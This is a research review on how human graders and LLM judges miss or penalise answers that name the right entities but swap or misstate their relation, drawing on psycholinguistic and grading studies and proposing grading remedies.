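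Research on "good-enough" comprehension, by Ferreira and other psycholinguists, deals more directly with how people work out who did what. Beucler and colleagues describe readers as processing a sentence in two ways at once, one using quick shortcuts and the other working out the full structure. The quick process often finishes first and can leave the reader with the wrong meaning. In "The old man the boats", for example, most readers first take "man" as a noun, although it is the verb.

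The same thing could happen with roles. Someone may read "Google was bought by YouTube" as "Google bought YouTube" because they expect large companies to buy smaller ones. A grader who misread the answer this way would pass it. The Moses questions can't test this prediction, because most of them change a name and leave the roles the same.

### Evidence from marking

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?*, recruited 20 university staff with teaching experience to mark short answers by American tenth-grade students on a scale from 0 to 3. The graders first practised with the rubric and sample answers. They then scored 60 answers, with ten graders marking each one, and highlighted the words that raised or lowered the quality of the answer.

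Graders highlighted at least one strength in 74.5% of the 600 gradings and at least one fault in 42.5%. Even when an answer's official score was 0 or 1, they highlighted a fault only 52.3% of the time, about as often as a strength (53.7%). Graders may be looking for correct material and giving credit when they find it, which would favour near misses. But many weak answers are weak because they leave something out. Graders can't highlight missing text, which may also help explain why they highlighted faults less often.

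In the halo effect, a good overall impression raises the marks for separate qualities. An answer with the right companies, year and price may look so well informed that the grader assumes the relation is right too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites work from 1920 and 1981 on halo effects in human ratings as a reason to judge each criterion separately. That work makes the problem plausible for near misses but doesn't show how often it leads to a false pass.

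Human graders may also reward length. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compared 18 language models with human raters on 1,000 school essays. The human scores correlated with essay length at .73, compared with a median of .42 for the models' scores. The human correlation was still .64 after the researchers controlled for the median model's score. Longer essays often develop their arguments better, so this doesn't prove a bias, but graders could be rewarding the amount of relevant material more than its accuracy.

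Graders may also reward the right terms even when the explanation is wrong. That would help explain why wording alone predicted human marks so well in the study by Higgins and colleagues, but it would be explained equally well if students usually connected the terms correctly.

Graders often disagree with one another. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, only 57% of the scores matched either of the two official scores for the answer. Rao and Callison-Burch compared each rater with the rounded average of the others in six sets of human ratings, covering essays, chatbot dialogues and long answers to questions. Exact agreement ranged from 51.4% to 72.6% across the sets. All these scales had several levels, so many disagreements may have been by a single level.

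Partial credit gives graders more room to differ on near misses. One grader may deduct a point from "Florey assisted the Oxford team" for understating Florey's role, while another deducts nothing. Averaging the two marks hides the fact that the graders read the answer differently.

None of these marking studies isolates relation errors or compares near misses with other wrong answers, so they can't give a false-pass rate for either. The argument that human graders are lenient towards near misses is based on the Moses experiments and general marking habits.

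### Do people overlook "minor errors"?

More direct evidence may come from Rao and Callison-Burch, who recently wrote that LLM essay graders "penalize minor errors that humans discount". If a wrong relation counted as a minor error, this would mean that people are more lenient than language models towards near misses.

The claim comes from *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026). The minor errors it refers to are mistakes in spelling, grammar, punctuation and capitalisation. The researchers compared human scores with those of six GPT and Llama models on 5,269 essays from three sets, and read essays on which the scores differed widely. They also ran a grammar checker on the essays that people had given full marks, and it found at least one error in each. The models often scored such essays lower and mentioned the errors in their feedback.

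Mathew and colleagues suggest that people tolerate small language errors when the argument is well developed, but add in a footnote that existing datasets can't test this. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) mentions earlier research that is evidence against it, in which human raters gave very different scores to texts with and without spelling errors.

The essays would have been a poor test of factual relations in any case, because two of the three sets come from a public collection that replaces the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders such as "@ORGANIZATION1". A grader can't check who bought whom without the names.

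The study's models tended to give higher marks than people did to short, underdeveloped essays that addressed the question, so it doesn't show that models are generally stricter either. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) reported harsher scores from models, but *Close in Order, Off in Scale* attributes such results to the particular models tested.

### What a grading team can do

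The simplest change is to mark the relation separately, before entering the total. The most direct evidence comes from language models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLM essay scoring, found that the halo effect fell by half when the model scored each quality in a separate call. The test was exploratory, and the audit did not establish whether models show a stronger halo effect than trained people do.

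A separate mark for the relation might mainly make human graders more suspicious. Participants who looked only for errors caught more of them but also raised more false alarms, and students missed half the errors even with "can't say" in view on every question. A box labelled "Is the relation correct?" could likewise fail to make graders notice errors. It may still be worth having where a false pass does more harm than a false rejection, but the team should count both kinds of mistake.

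A more promising change is to have graders restate the claim before they mark it. For the YouTube question, graders could fill in two blanks, "buyer" and "company bought", from the answer before they see the reference answer. If the answer swaps the roles, both blanks will differ from the reference. The support for this comes from the experiment that asked which sea Moses parted, which, like the blanks, directed attention to the detail that separates a true statement from a false one. Nobody in that experiment restated a claim or marked an answer, so a team should try the form on a small batch first. Even if the form catches no more errors, it will show whether two graders who disagree read the answer differently or only judged it differently.

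Graders should have the reference answer in front of them when they give the final mark, even if they know the subject. Kamas and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment in which participants read questions containing either the right name or a wrong one, and later had to supply the name themselves. They gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time if they had seen it earlier, and 2.7% of the time if they had seen the right one. Graders who read "Florey discovered penicillin" fifty times may become less sure that it is wrong.

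More time should help graders, though probably not enough on its own. Beucler and colleagues found gains of 15 to 21 percentage points when people could think for as long as they liked, but the comparison was with answers given under a five-second limit while memorising a pattern, and few graders work under those conditions. Speckmann and Unkelbach offered money for correct answers in two experiments, which weakened the illusion only slightly.

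Highlighting important words may slow graders down without directing them to the relation. Zeng and colleagues tested highlighting in a second experiment with ten of their graders. Five saw answers in which a language model had highlighted the words it weighted most heavily, and five saw plain text. Chance-corrected agreement with the official scores was .74 with highlighting and .71 without. Graders took 55 seconds per answer with highlighting and 42 without. With five people in each group, the difference in agreement could easily be chance, and the extra time might explain it just as well as the highlighting. For near misses, highlighting "YouTube" and "Google" could make grading less accurate, because both names are correct and the error is in the relation between them.

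If there isn't time to mark every answer slowly, graders can record how confident they are in each mark and pass the ones they are unsure about to a second person. In experiments by Beucler and colleagues, people were less confident in first answers that they later changed than in those they kept. But when they had missed an error, their confidence still averaged about 72 out of 100, so a second grader who sees only the low-confidence marks will not see all the mistakes.

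## LLM judges that compare an answer with a reference

Human graders may compare an answer only roughly with the facts. An LLM judge with a reference answer in its prompt should easily spot a swapped buyer, but test results conflict. Judges passed most of the wrong answers in one test, while in another they passed hardly any but rejected about a fifth of the correct ones.

### Trivia answers in 2024

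Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, deliberately chose an easy task so that they could attribute disagreements to the judge rather than the question. Nine language models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with lists of accepted answers. The thirteen judges that marked the answers correct or incorrect were eleven language models, from the small Gemma 2B to GPT-4 Turbo, plus exact match and a "contains" match. Three people also marked 1,200 answers, and on average each agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time.

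Agreement corrected for chance was .96 among human graders and .87 to .88 between them and the three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Uncorrected percent agreement hid large differences in scores. Llama-3 8B agreed with the human graders on well over 80% of the answers overall, but it gave one of the nine models 82.75% when they gave that model 56.5%.

All these judges are now at least two years old, so their overall scores are weak evidence of how well current judges perform, but the breakdown by type of error is still useful. Thakur and colleagues labelled the errors in 900 answers from the smallest Llama 2 model and counted how many of each type the two leading judges caught.

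| Type of wrong answer | Caught by GPT-4 Turbo | Caught by Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Too many entities | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few entities | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Under-specified | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Other | 20.0% | 40.0% |

One example question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. An answer that lists James I includes a wrong entity. An answer that gives "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers is under-specified.

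The under-specified row doesn't show how judges handle near misses, even though both kinds of answer share a lot with the reference. "Edward" is an incomplete answer for Edward VI but not a false one, so a judge that accepts it might still reject "YouTube bought Google", which is false. The test also can't have included many near misses, because most of the answers were only a few words long, and when an answer is just a name, the question supplies the relation.

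In their guidelines for human graders, Thakur and colleagues said to mark under-specified answers wrong, but in the standard prompt they only asked the judges whether the answer was correct, given the references. A judge that passed "Edward" may therefore have applied a more generous rule rather than overlooked the missing detail. When the guidelines were added to the prompt, the best judges agreed with people only slightly more often, but that comparison covers all types of answer, not just under-specified ones.

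Another problem is that the published shares of the error types add up to 130.6%. Wrong entities account for 86.9%, under-specified answers for 37.3% and the other three types for 6.4%. Double labelling can't explain this, because at least 24.2% of the wrong answers would then have both of the main labels (86.9 + 37.3 − 100). GPT-4 Turbo missed only 1.7% of the wrong-entity answers, so it would have caught nearly all of those with both labels. That would be at least 61% of the under-specified answers, but the table gives 33.9%.

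A misprint seems more likely. If the under-specified share was 7.3%, the total would be 100.6%, and GPT-4 Turbo's catch rate across all types would be about 92%, close to the 91% that follows from the study's other results. The 33.9% would then come from only about 25 answers, assuming the small Llama model was wrong as often as in the main test.

### The leniency model

Thakur and colleagues model each judge's leniency with two probabilities. In their model, the judge applies the marking rule properly with probability Pc. Otherwise, it marks the answer correct with probability P+, whether or not the answer is right.

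A correct answer can pass because the judge applied the rule, or because it didn't and said "correct" anyway:

share of correct answers passed = Pc + (1 − Pc)P+

The judge can catch a wrong answer in the same two ways, except that the lucky guess must now be "incorrect":

share of wrong answers caught = Pc + (1 − Pc)(1 − P+)

The two shares add up to 1 + Pc, so subtracting 1 from their measured sum gives Pc. The false-pass rate is (1 − Pc)P+, so dividing it by 1 − Pc gives P+.

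For GPT-4 Turbo, Pc is .87 and P+ is .69. It therefore passes .87 + .13 × .69 = 96% of correct answers and catches .87 + .13 × .31 = 91% of wrong ones. The same sums for some of the other judges give:

| Judge | Pc | P+ | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | .87 | .69 | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3 70B | .87 | .90 | 99% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | .70 | .87 | 96% | 74% |
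| Llama-2 70B | .66 | .99 | over 99% | 66% |
| JudgeLM 7B | .68 | .19 | 74% | 94% |

Thakur and colleagues say that judges tend to mark answers "correct" when in doubt, because P+ was above .5 for ten of the eleven language models. The exception was JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for judging.

A high P+ doesn't always inflate scores. People marked about 70% of the answers correct, averaged over the nine answering models. Out of 100 answers, GPT-4 Turbo would pass about three wrong ones (30 × .09) and reject about three correct ones (70 × .04), so the mistakes would roughly cancel out. It actually scored seven of the nine models slightly lower than people did. Llama-3 70B, with a P+ of .90, scored all nine higher than people did.

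The model's weakness is its assumption that all wrong answers are equally hard to catch. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of wrong entities but 33.9% of under-specified answers, whereas the assumption implies a rate of about 91% for every type.

The estimates therefore depend on which mistakes the answering models make. If half the wrong answers had a wrong entity and half were under-specified, GPT-4 Turbo would catch 66% of them. If it still passed 96% of correct answers, Pc would fall to .62 and P+ would rise to .89. The judge would look far more lenient, although only the answers had changed. So a judge's P+ on trivia doesn't predict its false-pass rate on near misses.

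### Judges that agree too easily

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report a much worse result in *Beyond Consensus*. They gave 14 language models 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and asked for feedback to help each student fix the mistakes. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. One model's feedback already had labels, and labelling the other five models' feedback took about 200 hours.

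Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a pattern Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but passed the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

Accuracy doesn't reveal the bias because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that passes 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones is right about 91% of the time, while one that labels everything valid is right 92.5% of the time. The first judge would report that 94.4% of the feedback is valid, which is close to the true figure of 92.5% even though the judge misses three quarters of the invalid feedback.

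Four fifths of the invalid items were incorrect suggestions, and the rest referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Many of the incorrect suggestions presumably named a real line or variable but said something false about it, so they are closer to near misses than anything in the trivia test. The catch rates combine the two groups, so they are only weak evidence that judges find such errors hard.

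Jain and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. It passed 95.5% of the valid feedback but caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, up from 19.2% with a majority vote. They needed human labels to find that four votes was the best threshold.

The other remedy leaves the verdicts alone and corrects the total. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge passes a share v⁺ of valid items and catches a share v⁻ of invalid ones, then

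share the judge calls valid = g × v⁺ + (1 − g)(1 − v⁻)

With 14 models and 14 judges, this gives 196 such equations and 42 unknowns. Jain and colleagues used human labels for five models to set some of the unknowns and estimated the rest by regression. Their estimates of each model's share of valid feedback were off by at most 1.2 percentage points, compared with at most 2.8 for the veto.

This correction improves the average but doesn't identify the bad items. It also assumes that a judge's two rates stay the same across answering models, a weakness it shares with the leniency model. If a new model makes more near misses than earlier models, and judges wrongly accept near misses more often than other errors, the correction will overestimate how often the new model is right.

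### Judges that reject correct answers

Two studies from 2026 found the opposite. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 624 answers to general-knowledge questions while developing their own grader. An LLM judge that saw only the reference answers wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66. Most of the wrong rejections happened because the references left out a correct answer.

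They then scored 998 fresh answers and had people fact-check 400 of them. The checkers found 272 correct and 112 incorrect, and could not settle the other 16. The table gives the average score for wrong answers (lenient error) and the average shortfall from full marks for correct ones (strict error). All four graders used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the first three received only the references.

| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error |
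|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | .027 | .198 |
| Five-point scale | .071 | .161 |
| Score from 0 to 1 | .062 | .169 |
| FactForm | .073 | .082 |

Feng and colleagues designed FactForm, a grader that accepts an answer if it matches a reference. If there is no match, FactForm consults a short note that a separate call to the model has written from Wikipedia without seeing the answer. This reduced strict error to at most half that of the other judges, but FactForm was no better than them at catching wrong answers.

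An LLM judge was also strict in a study of legal questions. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people had sent to South Korea's fire agency, along with the official replies. GPT-4o answered the questions and then judged its own answers against the replies. Two of the researchers checked the verdicts.

People marked 72% of GPT-4o's answers correct. When GPT-4o graded the same answers, it passed 3.2% of the wrong ones (0.9% of all answers) and rejected 15% of the correct ones (10.8% of all answers). It gave itself a score about ten points lower than people did, so a preference for its own writing can't have had much effect here.

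Chae and colleagues also read some of the disputed answers. The false passes tended to be generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense, so they were incomplete rather than near misses. Some false rejections had too little detail for the judge, while others had more detail than a short official reply, and the judge apparently treated the extra information as a departure from that reply.

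These results fit those on the 996 science answers, where each of the three models rejected a larger share of the correct answers than the share of wrong answers it passed.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Reference | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | List of short answers | 9% | 4% |
| Jain and colleagues, most judges | None mentioned | Over 75% | Under 4% |
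| Feng and colleagues, correct/incorrect judge | List of short answers | About 3% | About 20% |
| Chae and colleagues, GPT-4o | One official reply | 3% | 15% |

The most obvious difference is that Jain and colleagues mention no reference answer among the things a judge must interpret, though they do mention the student's code, the assignment and the tests. Their judges had to work out without a reference whether a suggestion would fix the program, and a plausible suggestion is easy to accept even when it is wrong.

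The best evidence that a reference changes the direction of judges' errors comes from *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), which varied the reference and kept the answers and judges the same. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions with and without the official solution.

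Without the solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero. With it, that number fell to 2, but the number of answers that all five models gave zero and people gave full marks rose from 9 to 12. A solution shows a judge when a plausible number is wrong, but not how much rounding or rewording to allow, and it may make the judge more rigid. In one question about the lengths of two sports fields, the models rejected 9.361 yards because the solution was 9.4.

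The instructions can also make a judge stricter. GPT-4o had to check that each legal answer was "sufficiently comprehensive" as well as correct. The judge prompt in *Cortex* (2026) is similarly demanding. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the judge must mark "Malia" incorrect because one daughter is missing, and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" incorrect because Obama has no daughter named Susan. A judge using the prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues, which passes an answer if any part of it agrees with the reference, might well accept both.

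Judges also differ in how many wrong answers they accept when the task and instructions are the same. In the trivia test, Llama-2 70B accepted about 34% of the wrong answers and GPT-4 Turbo 9%. But a better model isn't necessarily a better judge of every task. Jain and colleagues found that even models that users rated highly could be poor at catching invalid feedback.

Finally, the wrong answers differ in that a wrong name is easy to compare with a list of names, while a wrong suggestion about a program takes some reasoning to refute. The number of wrong answers also matters, at least for raw counts like Feng's 5 and 66. If most of the 624 answers were correct, the judge had few chances to make a lenient error. We can't calculate a false-pass rate from the 5 without knowing how many answers were wrong.

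Apart from the physics comparison, these studies changed several things at once, so they don't show how much each change contributed. For near misses, the wording of the reference probably matters most. A modern judge may catch most swaps if the reference is the full sentence "Google bought YouTube", but fewer if it is only "Google".

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges do so by putting wrong names in the references. For a question about a goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either another plausible goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or a random person. They wrote one answer to match the original reference and another to match the altered one. The judge was supposed to pass whichever answer matched the reference it was given, even if that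 answer was false.

Many judges couldn't grade by a key that contained a false name. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Judges did worst when the key and the answer contained the same false name, often rejecting an answer that plainly matched the key.

Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the judge's own knowledge caused the drop in accuracy. When they altered the answer key to match that knowledge, the drop almost disappeared. The drop was also larger for famous replacement names than for obscure ones, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

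Prompting helped only a little. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points with random names but reduced it with plausible ones.

Yeadon and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. They altered the official physics solutions, for example by flipping a sign or moving a decimal point, and the judges marked according to the false solutions. The average error in the five models' combined marks, as a share of the marks available, was .127 with no solution, .083 with the correct one and .316 with a false one. On five multi-mark questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that people had given full marks.

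The two studies may not conflict. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in the test with altered names, so it followed the false key nearly every time. Its successor, GPT-5.2, followed the false physics solutions. Lee and colleagues count following a false reference as good judging, while Yeadon and colleagues count it as a mistake.

The type of question probably matters too. A model may have memorized a famous name, but it has to calculate the force on the bottom of a swimming pool, so it has less basis for rejecting a number in the solution. The physics prompt also included instructions for the judges to compare each answer with the solution and be strict.

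Suppose someone paraphrases the 1945 Nobel Prize citation too loosely and writes "Florey discovered penicillin" as the reference answer. A judge that follows this reference will accept the same error in an answer, and may reject an answer that correctly says Florey's team turned penicillin into a drug. A judge that relies on its own knowledge may grade both correctly, but it will also overrule correct references whenever it has learned a popular mistake. The altered references in Lee's study had a wrong entity, so we can still only guess how judges treat a reference with a wrong relation.

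The judge could report a disputed reference answer for a person to check, but this may create extra work. When Feng and colleagues allowed judges to answer "cannot judge", 79% to 89% of the answers given this verdict were correct.

### Keeping the entity and changing the relation

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often LLM judges that are given a reference answer accept responses that name the right entity but give it the wrong relation. There is some evidence about how judges could make this mistake.

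Deng and colleagues replaced students' science answers with an uninformative word that fitted the context, such as "solution". The judge marked 4.6% of these correct and another 5% partially correct. Its explanations for these marks often relied on the question and the reference alone. In 2024, Thakur and colleagues similarly found that some judges accepted "Yes" and "Sure" as answers to trivia questions. They suspected that these judges had marked one of the references instead of the answer.

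The same habit could make a judge overlook a wrong relation. If the judge finds "Google" and "YouTube" in an answer and fills in the rest from the reference, it will grade "Google bought YouTube", whatever the answer said. This resembles the partial matching that psychologists propose for human readers. The error may be less likely with a complete sentence than with an empty word, since the sentence gives the judge a claim to grade.

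Shared details can also mislead a judge that compares database records. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) describes two records called "The Fast and the Furious" with the same director, one for the 2001 film and the other for the whole series. A matching system correctly treated them as different, but the judge gave that decision only 3 out of 10. This is a single example from a different task, but it shows a model giving too much weight to what two descriptions have in common.

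Some existing prompts and forms could make judges less likely to overlook the relation. When an answer mentions several entities, the judge prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tells the judge to grade only what the answer says about the entity in the question. If the question is who bought YouTube, a judge following this rule should look for YouTube's buyer, not just the word "Google", and so should notice that "YouTube bought Google" doesn't name the buyer.

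Wang and colleagues also give their judge the type of relation involved and require a reason with the verdict. For the YouTube question, the prompt could specify that the relation is a purchase and that its direction matters. A written reason lets a person check whether the judge correctly identified the buyer.

FactForm separately checks for a "material error", meaning a false statement about what was asked. A material error cuts the main part of the score to a quarter, even if the answer matches a reference. If the judge treated "YouTube bought Google" as a match for "Google" but flagged the material error, the score would be at most .9 × .25 + .1 = .325 out of 1. If it didn't flag the error, the score could be 1. FactForm's overall lenient error of .073 doesn't show how often the judge would detect such a swap.

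## Checking long answers for wrong relations

If someone asks a language model how penicillin became a medicine, the reply may run to several paragraphs, and many different replies would be correct. For questions like this, the grader usually has no reference answer and has to find any mistake by reading. One sentence might claim that Florey purified the drug while Chain oversaw the animal experiments. That swaps their roles, but both men did work on penicillin, and everything else in the reply is true.

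A grader can miss the sentence with the wrong relation. In many tests, it can also notice the error but mislabel it, and the published scores often don't separate these two failures.

### Scores for each type of error

For FAVABench, Mishra and colleagues had several systems mark the errors in language models' responses and label each as one of six types. They scored each type separately, sentence by sentence. Precision is the share of sentences given a label that contain that type of error. Recall is the share of sentences containing that type of error that were given the label. F1 combines the two, as it does for word overlap.

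The table gives F1 out of 100 for responses from two models. FAVA is a 7-billion-parameter model that the team trained for this task.

| System marking the errors | ChatGPT's responses, relation | ChatGPT's responses, entity | Llama-2 70B's responses, relation | Llama-2 70B's responses, entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28.6 | 19.5 | 15.6 | 24.7 |
| ChatGPT with retrieved documents | 19.2 | 28.1 | 24.2 | 33.7 |
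| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 38.6 | 60.0 | 55.5 |
| FAVA | 25.0 | 54.5 | 34.5 | 57.3 |

Relation errors scored lower than entity errors in six of the eight comparisons. But GPT-4's relation score was 16.6 on one model's responses and 60.0 on the other's, a gap that may reflect how few cases there were. The published scores are consistent with as few as 12 sentences with relation errors for ChatGPT and 26 for Llama-2 70B. With 12 such sentences, a system that labels 12 sentences as relation errors gets an F1 of 17 if two of the labels are right and 42 if five are.

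Rare errors also tend to get a lower F1 even when a system is equally good at finding them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sentences have an entity error and 20 have a relation error. A system catches 70% of each type and wrongly applies each label to 1% of the other sentences. It gets 140 entity labels right and 8 wrong, for an F1 of 80, and 14 relation labels right and about 10 wrong, for an F1 of 64. The 16-point difference arises only because relation errors are rarer.

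### Missing an error or mislabelling it

A grader can get a low F1 for relation errors even when it notices them, because it may label them as another type of error. Suppose one grader accepts "YouTube bought Google" as correct, while another marks it wrong but labels it an entity error. Both get zero recall for relation errors. The second grader also loses precision for entity errors, so it scores worse overall, even though it caught the false statement and the first grader didn't.

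*FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025) tested newer models on passages from FAVA's synthetic data, in which language models had planted the errors. The tested models had supporting text to check each passage against. This table shows the results for two of the six error types, including results for Phi-4, a smaller model that the team trained on the same kind of data.

| Model | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 |
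|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Relation | 53.3 | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| o3 | Entity | 64.6 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Relation | 34.8 | 46.0 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Entity | 22.9 | 68.3 | 34.3 |
| Phi-4, fine-tuned | Relation | 71.8 | 56.0 | 62.9 |
| Phi-4, fine-tuned | Entity | 41.7 | 80.0 | 54.9 |

GPT-4.1 mini had a slightly higher F1 on relation errors than on entity errors, while o3's F1 was much lower on relation errors. All three models had lower recall on relation errors, correctly labelling a smaller share of them than of entity errors.

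The figures fit a test set with 50 relation errors and 60 entity errors, so rarity can't explain much of the gap here. On those numbers, o3 used the relation label 30 times and was right 16 times, while GPT-4.1 mini used it 66 times and was right 23 times. The two models still got almost the same F1. GPT-4.1 mini's entity score was low because it used the entity label about 179 times for 60 errors.

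Both models had 100% recall when scored only on whether they detected an error in the text. If Tan and colleagues scored this by sentence, as Mishra and colleagues did, o3 flagged all 50 relation errors but gave 34 of them the wrong label. The wrong labels would be a problem for someone counting types of error, but no sentence with a relation error would have passed as true. If they scored whole passages, o3 might have flagged a passage for some other error and missed the wrong relation.

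The corrections suggest that o3 found errors but mislabelled them. Tan and colleagues also had the models rewrite the faulty passages, and GPT-4 Turbo then checked the facts in each version. The average score rose from 34.4 before editing to 92.6 after o3's edits and 66.9 after GPT-4.1 mini's. To raise the score that far, o3 must have found and fixed most of the errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that o3 was good at checking facts but less consistent in following the required format.

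Perfect recall came with false positives, with about 19% of o3's flags and 30% of GPT-4.1 mini's falling on text with no error. It is also not certain which model "o3" was, because Tan and colleagues describe it as another name for GPT-4o, which is a different model.

In the same team's test on financial answers, GPT-4.1 mini had a higher F1 than o3 for relations (55.2 against 46.6) but a much lower one for entities (19.8 against 63.8). However, the figures are consistent with only about 30 relation errors in the test.

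Labelling an error's type is difficult even when the error has already been found. In *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) showed models a true sentence beside an altered version and asked whether the change was an entity error, a relation error or a whole-sentence error. In one relation error, the tide of war turned "with" Japan instead of "against" it. Without training on the task, Phi-4 chose the right label for 66% of the English pairs. GPT-4o did best, but it often labelled whole-sentence errors as entity errors. People have trouble with these labels too, as shown by the low agreement on error types among FAVABench's annotators.

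The best figure for anyone who only needs to stop false statements is the share of relation errors that a system flagged under any label. Neither FAVABench nor the o3 comparison reports it.

### Are relation errors harder to notice?

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to answering this with a test that doesn't use labels. GPT-4 Turbo wrote long answers and then inserted errors into them. Graduate students checked that each change deserved a lower mark. An LLM judge then scored the original and altered answers separately, without a reference, and missed the error if the score stayed the same.

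One type of planted error replaced an entity with a wrong one. Another, called "opposite fact", negated a statement, for example by changing "will have" to "won't have". The negated statement has the right entities but the opposite relation, so it is a near miss but not a role swap. The table shows how often three judges missed these two types and two others when they had to explain their scores.

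| Judge | Wrong entity | Opposite fact | Wrong number | Fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51% | 46% | 59% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63% | 65% | 85% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75% | 81% | 89% | 88% |

All three judges missed many errors of every type. They missed more wrong numbers and removed facts than opposite facts. GPT-4 Turbo caught slightly more opposite facts than wrong entities, and the other two caught slightly fewer, but with about 90 answers of each type, these gaps of two to six percentage points could easily be chance.

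Current judges probably catch more, but the comparison between error types suggests that small errors in long answers are hard to notice in general. It doesn't show that wrong relations are especially hard. Role swaps, which the test didn't include, might be harder because they don't add a word that a judge can notice, as a negation does. "Florey purified the drug and Chain oversaw the experiments" looks like a normal sentence.

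The judges seem to have missed most of these errors, rather than detecting them without lowering the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues searched GPT-4 Turbo's explanations for signs that it had detected the errors it didn't penalize. They found such signs for 3 of the 44 wrong entities and 6 of the 42 opposite facts.

Lack of knowledge may be part of the reason. GPT-4 Turbo missed 54% of all the factual errors but only 25% of the errors planted in reasoning and mathematics answers. It could check those answers by redoing the calculation, but it can't work out who purified penicillin from the text alone.

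Some of GPT-4 Turbo's apparent error detection reflected a general tendency to find fault, as with people who look only for errors. It also changed its score for 29% of harmless rewordings. With a grading rubric, it did so for only 4%, but it missed more errors, including 67% of wrong entities and 65% of opposite facts. The rubric used a scale from 1 to 3, which leaves little room to lower the score for one wrong sentence. A scale from 1 to 5 helped slightly.

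Seeing the correct version helped much more. When GPT-4 Turbo had to choose between the original and the altered answer, with detailed rules and a named quality to judge, it failed to prefer the original in 28% of cases with a wrong entity and 27% of cases with an opposite fact. When it scored the altered answer with the original as a reference, it gave full marks to 9% of the answers with a wrong entity and none of those with an opposite fact. But it also withheld full marks from 37% of the harmless rewordings, so the reference made it stricter with harmless changes as well as errors.

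### What FRANK adds

Pagnoni and colleagues used FRANK to test which types of errors older automatic metrics detect in news summaries. They measured how well each metric's scores matched human judgements, then left out one group of errors at a time. If leaving out a group made the match worse, the metric had been detecting those errors.

One of the groups covers errors within a single statement, including wrong predicates, wrong entities and swapped roles. ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric, correlated negatively with these errors, as one would expect, since it ignores who did what. FactCC, a classifier trained to decide whether an article supports a sentence, detected this group best, but its overall correlation with human judgements was only .20. Because the group combines relation errors with entity errors, the results for the two can't be compared.

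Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, did separate predicate errors from entity errors. They asked GPT-4 to rate each FRANK summary from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to its article. The correlation between its ratings and human labels was −.03 for predicate errors and −.02 for entity errors. GPT-4 was no worse on relations only because its ratings were almost unrelated to the human labels for either type. GPT-3.5 did better on predicate errors than on entity errors by rank correlation (.33 against .18), but both figures were below .02 by ordinary correlation, so that result is hard to trust.

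Fu and colleagues also tried checking summaries with questions. A language model wrote a question about the summary with a short noun phrase as its answer, answered it from the article, and compared the two answers. This method can miss wrong relations. Suppose a summary says the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine that it actually approved. The question might be "What did the regulator reject?" A model reading the article could easily reply "the Ebola vaccine", just as people reply "two" to the question about Moses. The answers would match and the summary would pass. GPT-4's scores from this method had almost no correlation with predicate errors (−.004).

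### Splitting an answer into claims

The usual way to check a long answer is to divide it into pieces small enough to look up. FActScore, which Mishra and colleagues used as a baseline, works like this:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims, each stating one fact.
2. For each claim, the system retrieves passages that might confirm or refute it, in this case from a Wikipedia article.
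3. A language model reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.

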